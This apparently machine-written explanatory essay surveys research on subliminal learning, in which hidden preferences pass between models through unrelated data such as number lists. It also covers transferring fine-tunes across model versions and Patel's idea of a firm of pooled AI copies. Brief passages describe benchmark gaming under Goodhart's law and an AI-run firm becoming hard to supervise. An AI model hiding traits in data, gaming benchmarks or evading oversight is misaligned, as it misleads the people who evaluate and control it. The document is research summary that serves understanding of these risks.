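where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying each entry of this step by the matching entry of Δ and adding up the results gives η|JΔ|², which is never negative. So the first step moves the student partly towards the teacher's weights, unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs at all. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof guarantees this only for the first step. Later steps may lead elsewhere, especially if the teacher has moved far from the shared start.

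*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a test with image classifiers. A teacher model learns to recognise handwritten digits but also has extra, untrained outputs. A student model learns only to reproduce those extra outputs on random noise, and it gets better at recognising digits without seeing any during training.

The proof assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in the number experiments the teacher often has only an instruction in its context window. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such an instruction acts much like adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activations. The student learns to add a similar list to its own activations. Undoing that change in the trained student removed more than half of the effect.

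Different models represent cats with different activations, so the list is of little use in another model. When Blank and colleagues added OLMo's own lists for various traits to its activations, OLMo got worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had produced under the same instructions. Long and Paulo (2026) found in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* that the numbers that best shift a preference vary between models, and even between training runs that differ only in their random start.

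### How close the models have to be

A shared start is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested small models called Pythia, some of which differ only in their starting weights or in the order of their training text. They trained many students and counted how many had a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student. The last column of the table covers only those students.

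| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median increase in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different text order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same text order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and text order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

Some of the preference passed between even the least similar models, though far less than between similar ones. This contradicts *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that the models must share a starting point. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came from long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

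A shared base model isn't always enough for subliminal learning. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral. The training method also matters. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed the effect to LoRA adapters because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Feng and colleagues found that training all the weights also works with enough data, although transferring a preference for dogs took a million lists.

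Preferences pass between different models more easily when the meaning of the training text is related to the preference. In one experiment, a teacher model with a strong preference for Catholicism answered ordinary questions, and a filter removed answers that hinted at it. About one in 200 of the remaining answers still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When Feng and colleagues regenerated the data and used a stricter filter, student models with the smallest adapters named Catholicism about half as often. Any model can learn from the meaning of "grace", but the pattern in numbers generated by a model that prefers cats is useful mainly to closely related models.

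### Adding an old fine-tune to the next version

A new version of a model is often closely related to the old one, so the simplest way to keep a fine-tune is to add its task vector to the new weights. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) took the changes that had turned the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.0 base model into an assistant and added them to the Llama 3.1 base model of the same size, with no further training. The table shows the scores in per cent.

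| Test | Llama 3.0 assistant | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 base with 3.0's changes | Llama 3.1 assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 81.1 | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Harder maths | 28.8 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| General knowledge | 64.9 | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 |
| Following instructions | 76.6 | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |

The changes from the old fine-tuning gave the new base model 78% of the improvement in school maths that its own fine-tuning did, but only 34% in harder maths. Even so, the combined model scored within about a point of the old assistant on three of the four tests. The effects of the old fine-tuning had therefore carried over almost completely, and the new base model added little except in following instructions. Most of the new assistant's advantage came from better fine-tuning, which the combined model didn't have.

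The method also worked for Turkish. Llama 3.1's assistant scored 27.7% on a general knowledge test in Turkish, and adding the changes from a Turkish fine-tune of Llama 3.0 raised this to 43.2%. In Sinhala, the new assistant already did better than the old model's Sinhala fine-tune, and adding the old changes lowered its score slightly, from 33.0% to 32.3%. It therefore makes sense to test the new model alone before adding the changes from an old fine-tune.

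Lin and colleagues measured how much closeness between models matters using five checkpoints from a single training run of OLMo 2, each fine-tuned on the same maths problems. The final checkpoint scored 65.5% on school maths before fine-tuning and 75.5% afterwards. Adding the fine-tuning changes from the previous checkpoint, halfway through the last stage of training, to the original final checkpoint gave 77.1%. Changes from the end of the previous stage gave 70.3%, about half the normal gain. Changes from a much earlier checkpoint cut the score to 19.6%.

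Those checkpoints all had the same shape and starting weights, so a long stretch of further training alone was enough to make a fine-tune harmful. The hospital's K3 adapter would fit Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made by training K3 further, but the hospital would have to test it to find out whether it still helped.

Even a bad transfer can be a good starting point for further training if the training data still exists. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the model that had scored 19.6%, it reached 78.6%, three points more than ordinary fine-tuning had achieved. Part of this advantage may come from extra training, since the transferred changes were originally learned from the same problems.

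### Reordering the units first

If the new model had different starting weights, engineers can try to put the units in matching order before adding the task vector. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called TransFusion. It pairs units that have similar weights in the two base models and reorders the task vector to match. In a transformer, some units work in groups called attention heads, so TransFusion pairs whole heads first and then the units within them, to avoid mixing units from different heads.

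The researchers tested TransFusion on two image models of the same shape, trained on different collections of pictures. Adding a task vector for reading house numbers without reordering lowered the new model's accuracy from 46% to 24%. With TransFusion, accuracy rose to just under 50%. Gains on three other tasks ranged from 0.2 to 5.0 percentage points.

That avoids the damage but recovers very little of the skill. The largest gain was in classifying satellite images, where the new model went from 49% to 54%. The original fine-tuned model had scored above 95%, so only about a tenth of the possible improvement carried over. Using ten labelled images per category to set how strongly to change each layer raised the gain in reading house numbers from 3.6 to 10.5 points, so even a little saved data is useful.

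### Copying the effect instead of the weights

Reordering can't help when the new model has more or wider layers. *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called ARIADNE that copies the changes fine-tuning made to the old model's activations.

It runs the old base model, the old fine-tuned model and the new base model on the same examples. Comparing the two base models gives a table, Q, that translates the old model's activations into the new model's. The desired effect on a layer of the new model is then

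D = (S′ − S)Q,

where S and S′ are the old model's activations before and after fine-tuning. ARIADNE finds the weight change ΔW that comes closest to producing this effect by minimising

|HΔW − D|² + λ|ΔW|²,

where H is the input to the part of the new model that it changes. The second term keeps the change small. A standard formula gives the answer directly, so the new model needs no training.

The researchers moved fine-tunes for eight image tasks from a smaller model to a larger one. This raised the larger model's average accuracy from 73.9% to 84.5%, about half of the gain from fine-tuning it directly, which brought it to 94.6%. Moving fine-tunes from the larger model to the smaller one kept 46% of the gain. The best earlier method they tested raised the larger model only to 77.1%, and took about half an hour per task instead of a minute.

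The averages combine very different results. Accuracy on house numbers rose from 67.7% to 90.9%, while accuracy on car models didn't change. The larger model already recognised 93.0% of the cars, and fine-tuning it directly on them would have added only two points.

Other methods convert adapters directly. *Cross-LoRA* matches the main patterns in two models' weights, needs no training data, and reports good results between Qwen, Llama and Gemma. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces a similar method for image generators, which relies on the strong resemblance between layers in different versions of a model. LoRA-X restricts an adapter during its original training to make it easier to move later, according to *GRAFT* (2026). That would suit a hospital that expects to change models, but it can't help with an existing adapter.

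### Letting the old model teach the new one

In distillation, the new model learns from the old one's answers, so their weights don't have to match and the two models can have completely different architectures.

The hospital can do this even if it has deleted most of its letters. *GRAFT* describes Trans-LoRA, a method that starts with a few real examples and has a model generate many more like them. A second network filters out the generated examples that don't look real. The old model, with its adapter, then answers the remaining examples, and a new adapter on the new model learns to reproduce those answers.

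A student can also learn from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word. These contain more information than a finished answer, but the two models must divide text into tokens in similar ways. Tang and colleagues used only the tokens that both models shared, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Much of it passed through the probabilities of animal names. In a related experiment that left those names out, almost none of the preference passed from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million.

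Anything the examples don't show is therefore likely to be lost. Suppose the old model has learned to mention kidney function when a patient takes a certain drug, but none of the generated cases includes that drug. A student with the same base model might pick up some of this habit from unrelated letters, as the letter-counting students did, but a student with a different base model probably wouldn't. The hospital might not notice until a letter failed to mention kidney function.

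Training on another model's outputs can also damage existing abilities. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that Qwen gave a valid answer about 99% of the time when asked for its favourite animal after training on ordinary numbers, but only about 50% after training on numbers from teacher models that loved a particular animal. Students of teachers that loved a politician became less likely to decline to name a favourite politician, although the numbers had nothing to do with politics.

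In Tang and colleagues' experiments, long training on numbers made Pythia worse at predicting ordinary text even when the teacher had no added preference. The same kind of training did OLMo very little harm. Lists of numbers are also extreme training data for a language model, so discharge letters would probably do less harm. The hospital should still test the new model on work that the letters don't cover.

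Distillation requires only a model's answers, so a company can also use it on a rival's model without seeing its weights. Keeping the weights secret therefore only partly protects a skill if customers can ask the model for thousands of examples of it.

### What moves without conversion

Prompts, notes and saved examples are text, so any language model can read them, but they may work differently in a new model. In Dong and colleagues' Frozen Lake experiment, for instance, a small model learned less from a larger model's notes than from its own.

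A fine-tune can also depend on the opening prompt used in training, even if nobody regards that prompt as part of it. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, using a standard opening prompt that called the model ChatGPT. With the same weights, the trained model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, 0.9% under one that called it Qwen, and 13.0% with no opening prompt. If the hospital moved its model to software with a different standard prompt, a trained habit might disappear even though the file had been copied perfectly.

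The most useful things to keep are the examples used for fine-tuning and a set of test cases, because the hospital can use them with any future model. Privacy rules may force it to delete real patients' letters, but doctors could invent cases and correct the letters the model drafts for them.

Testing takes longer than copying the text. Suppose doctors would accept 95% of the old model's letters but only 90% of the new one's. Detecting this difference reliably would take about 430 letters from each model. At two minutes per letter, a doctor would need about 29 hours to read all 860.

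## Would pooled learning speed up AI progress? The proposal of a firm of copies

A hospital that changes models has to transfer its letter-writing skill once and then check the result. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagined a company that transfers skills continuously, with millions of copies sending what they learn to one central model. He developed the essay with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Bostrom and Hinton had already argued that digital minds could share what they learn, and Patel asked what a business would look like if they did. He was only 25% sure that his answer was roughly right.

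### A chief executive with a million copies

Patel assumes AI that can do almost anything a person can do. In his example, Google could then copy its best engineers, or a whole team that had worked well together. It could also replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

The human Sundar Pichai learns about the company from reports that other people have filtered. The central AI, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", would learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision its copies had seen. It would keep producing specialists, such as data centre operators who know every component, and absorb what they learned on the job.

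Patel expects these specialists to differ more in their skills than in the facts they hold, because facts take up little room in a model. He points out that a model with seven billion weights already contains more knowledge about particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert has. If a human-level model has a trillion weights, seven billion is 0.7% of them.

Mega-Sundar could absorb its copies' knowledge through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to its weights. Patel writes that every bit of the copies' tacit knowledge would survive. Current methods fall well short of this, since summaries leave things out, new lessons overwrite old ones, and specialists get harder to merge the longer they train apart. Patel suggests in a footnote that some loss could be useful, since copies communicating in a limited number of tokens would have to work out what mattered.

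Reading everything the copies wrote would be affordable. A million copies writing nonstop at K3's speed would produce about 2.8 trillion tokens a day. Reading them at K3's prices would cost $8.5 million a day, or $3.1 billion a year, far less than the $100 billion a year Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend on running mega-Sundar. But with a context window of a million tokens, mega-Sundar would have to read each day's output in 2.8 million separate batches. It would then need more summaries, or training, to combine what it had found.

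### Learning every job at once

Patel soon came to see continual learning as the key ability that AI lacked. That June, he wrote on his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) site that he had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for the podcast. He rated the models five out of ten at tasks such as tidying transcripts, and unlike his human editors, they didn't improve with practice. He compared correcting a model through its prompt to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil written notes on the mistake. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him about the problem.

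Patel argued that if models could learn on the job and combine their lessons, a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy. It might then become superintelligent without further improvement in its algorithms. He called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

A year later, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel estimated that AI companies use 30% to 50% of their computing to run models for users, and that this does almost nothing to improve the models. He imagined an AI that works alongside someone for a week. If the user gives it a thumbs up, the base model trains to act as the experienced copy would, much as in Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation. More speculatively, the model could build simulations of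 the user's work and practise in them.

Longer context windows could make this training unnecessary if six months of work fitted into one, but Patel doubts that this would scale. He uses Llama 3 70B as an example. Its 70 billion weights of 16 bits each learned from 15 trillion tokens, so training stored an average of

(70 billion × 16)/15 trillion ≈ 0.075 bits per token.

In the context window, the same model stores 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times as much. That detail helps the model learn from a single example, but the memory needed grows with every day of work.

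### Experience at the world's pace

Pooling can't shorten the wait for real-world results. Suppose the hospital wants to learn which instructions keep patients from being readmitted within 30 days. Ten thousand instances can try different wordings at the same time, but nobody will know the results for 30 days. If each round of letters builds on the results of the last, the hospital can run only 12 rounds a year.

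*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) uses this limit to argue that automating AI research won't quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. Models get good at what they can practise, and for most jobs the necessary records don't exist, so even a model that needs far fewer examples would have none to learn from. The internet is full of advice on negotiating, for example, but has few complete records of negotiations and their results.

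Simulations can't fill the gap if the simulator doesn't know how people will react. A company finds out whether customers want a product by offering it to them. Reed expects an AI that improves itself in a closed data centre to get better at benchmarks without getting much better at the work those benchmarks are meant to measure. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular programming test.

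Reed admits that the claim about missing data is partly a guess. The claim also applies much less to fields where a computer can check the answer. OpenAI's agents proved their Navier–Stokes result without waiting for real-world feedback, and Reed accepts that coding is an exception.

The argument is also less damaging to Patel's firm than to a closed data centre, because the firm's copies already work in the outside world. If Reed is right, their experience is even more valuable, but gathering it will take longer than the idea of an intelligence explosion suggests.

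### Ten thousand instances, 6,320 lessons

Many copies will learn the same thing. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a lot from their work and the next thousand to add less.

Suppose a job contains M equally likely lessons, and each of n instances meets one at random. The chance that they all miss a particular lesson is (1 − 1/M)ⁿ, so the average number of different lessons they find is

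M[1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ].

The table shows the results for a job with 10,000 lessons.

| Instances | Different lessons found | Lessons found by at least two instances |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 6,320 | 2,640 |
| 20,000 | 8,650 | 5,940 |
| 40,000 | 9,820 | 9,080 |

Doubling the number of instances from 10,000 to 20,000 adds only 37% more lessons, because instances often learn the same ones. Pooling still saves a lot of time. If each instance meets one lesson a day, 10,000 instances find as many different lessons in a day as a single instance would in 27 years. The overlap mainly reduces the benefit of adding copies to an already large group.

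Some lessons are needed more often than others. Suppose half of all tasks involve one of 100 common lessons, and the other half involve one of a million rare ones. Then 10,000 instances find about 5,090 lessons and 20,000 find about 10,050, so doubling the group almost doubles the number of lessons found. But most of these lessons will hardly ever come up again, so the chance that the next task needs a lesson an instance has already found rises only from 50.2% to 50.5%.

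A rare lesson is worth much more if it helps with many other tasks. A copy that finds a better way to train models could improve every later model, while a hospital's discovery about one unusual patient may never matter elsewhere. Pooling may therefore have much larger benefits in AI research than in consulting.

Patel doesn't expect these benefits to give one company a permanent lead. He thinks the first version of continual learning will only partly work, and that competitors will soon see how it works and copy it. In December 2025 he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

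### Deciding which lessons are right

Adding copies helps more with checking lessons than with finding them. In the table, going from 10,000 to 20,000 instances more than doubles the number of lessons that a second instance can confirm. But two copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a lesson is right. Vaid's experiments also showed that a bad habit can spread quickly once a system has accepted it.

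Patel's weekly thumbs up would be an outside judgment, but a week's work may contain hundreds of decisions. A user could approve a report without noticing that the AI got one figure by a method that usually fails. Training on the whole week's work would then teach that method along with the good ones.

Drawing on the writer Gwern Branwen, Patel argues that a company's internal planning can be more efficient than market competition in the short run, but the company as a whole still needs profits and losses as a slower, unbiased check. This is one reason he doubts that a single firm would take over the entire economy, even though easy communication between copies would let firms grow much larger.

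Profit is a very coarse test of individual lessons. If sales fall after mega-Sundar absorbs a million reports, the company knows that something went wrong, but not which report led to the mistake. Patel also notes that outside shareholders would know almost nothing compared with the AI running the company, which would make the AI harder to supervise.

### Training each new model on everything so far

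AI companies may not need continual learning to speed up their own research. They could save records of what their agents do and add them to the next model's training data. If a company released a new model every two months, a lesson would take a month on average to reach the next model, and agents could share it through written notes in the meantime. *Prosaic Continual Learning* goes further and argues that context and memory can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes.

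The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defended a similar view in a comment on Patel's June 2025 post. He expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best people at learning from a few examples. AI companies can make up for slow learning by using far more data and practice than any person gets, because they train a model once and use it many times. He estimated that a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while training runs would soon use 10²⁷, or about 3,300 lifetimes' worth.

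One of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of rapid AI progress, described a middle way in another comment. A company would fine-tune its model every week, and later every day, on more and more data from real work. Better methods would come later, as AI sped up the research. Until then, the company would probably need replay to limit forgetting.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, offers some indirect support for the view that AI research doesn't need continual learning. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), he gave an over 60% chance that by the end of 2028 AI could build its own successor without human involvement. He argues that AI advances mostly through engineering, in which researchers make a system larger, see what breaks and fix it.

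Work of this kind often gives a clear result quickly, so a model with fixed weights can keep trying. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. In another test, AI agents try to improve small language models. The best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by human researchers.

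Clark doesn't think AI can invent radical new ideas yet, but he thinks it may not need to. If continual learning depends on such an idea, though, engineering skill alone may not be enough to achieve continual learning. Patel made a stronger version of this objection in December 2025. He found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn would discover how to give AI that ability.

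Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match or beat the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics helped persuade him, because AI research also has many problems with measurable answers. He still thinks that models learn poorly on the job, but no longer expects this to prevent them from speeding up AI research.

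### What AI already contributes to its own development

The most detailed public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on a capability index since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI was adding roughly 70% to the earlier rate of progress by the first estimate and roughly 30% by the second.

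*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, where Reed would also expect fast progress, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to appear to be accelerating, as invertedpassion (2026) points out in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*.

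Google DeepMind's evidence is more mixed. In October 2026, it published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, and Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's capability index had risen at a steady rate, though Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

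In late November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* ("Why is Gemini suddenly doing well again?", 2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in August that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier AI laboratory.

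Both statements could be true. If each improvement takes twice as much work as it did a year ago, and AI doubles what the researchers can do, progress stays steady even though AI contributes a great deal. The October report is better evidence about speed because it describes a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining a commercial recovery.

None of this shows how much pooled experience contributes. A capability index scores finished models, and a score could rise because agents wrote better training code or because the company trained the model on what earlier copies had learned at work.

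### Whether research skill is enough

Patel, Reed and Greenblatt all accept that learning from real work would be valuable. They disagree about whether AI needs much more experience outside the laboratory before it can outperform people at most jobs.

Patel now thinks AI research can go a long way first, because improvements in learning tend to be general. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he cites the transformer, which researchers invented for translation and later used to generate images. A critic, Cindy Wu, argues that most of the difficulty is in defining a good measure of progress. In response, Patel suggests measuring how well a model predicts text it hasn't trained on, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.

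Wu also stresses the need for data. Patel describes a study he funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training from 2019 to 2026 than better architectures did. He says the improvements in public datasets came mainly from filtering and from artificial data, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other subjects. That supports his view of pre-training but is weaker evidence about learning a particular job. To train models for particular jobs, AI companies still buy thousands of practice environments, and invertedpassion describes human experts designing the tasks for one narrow kind of work at a time. This fits Reed's view better, although AI agents increasingly help build the environments too.

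Even people who take the idea of an automated firm seriously disagree about when to expect it. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil, who helped develop the essay on such firms, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who takes the other side, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%.

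An AI company could test part of this disagreement now by training two versions of a model with the same amount of computing and giving only one of them records of copies' work in real businesses. It could then try both in businesses that had supplied no data. If the version with the records did much better, that would support Reed's view that AI needs experience outside the laboratory. If the two did about equally well, that would strengthen Patel's case that research inside the laboratory can come first.
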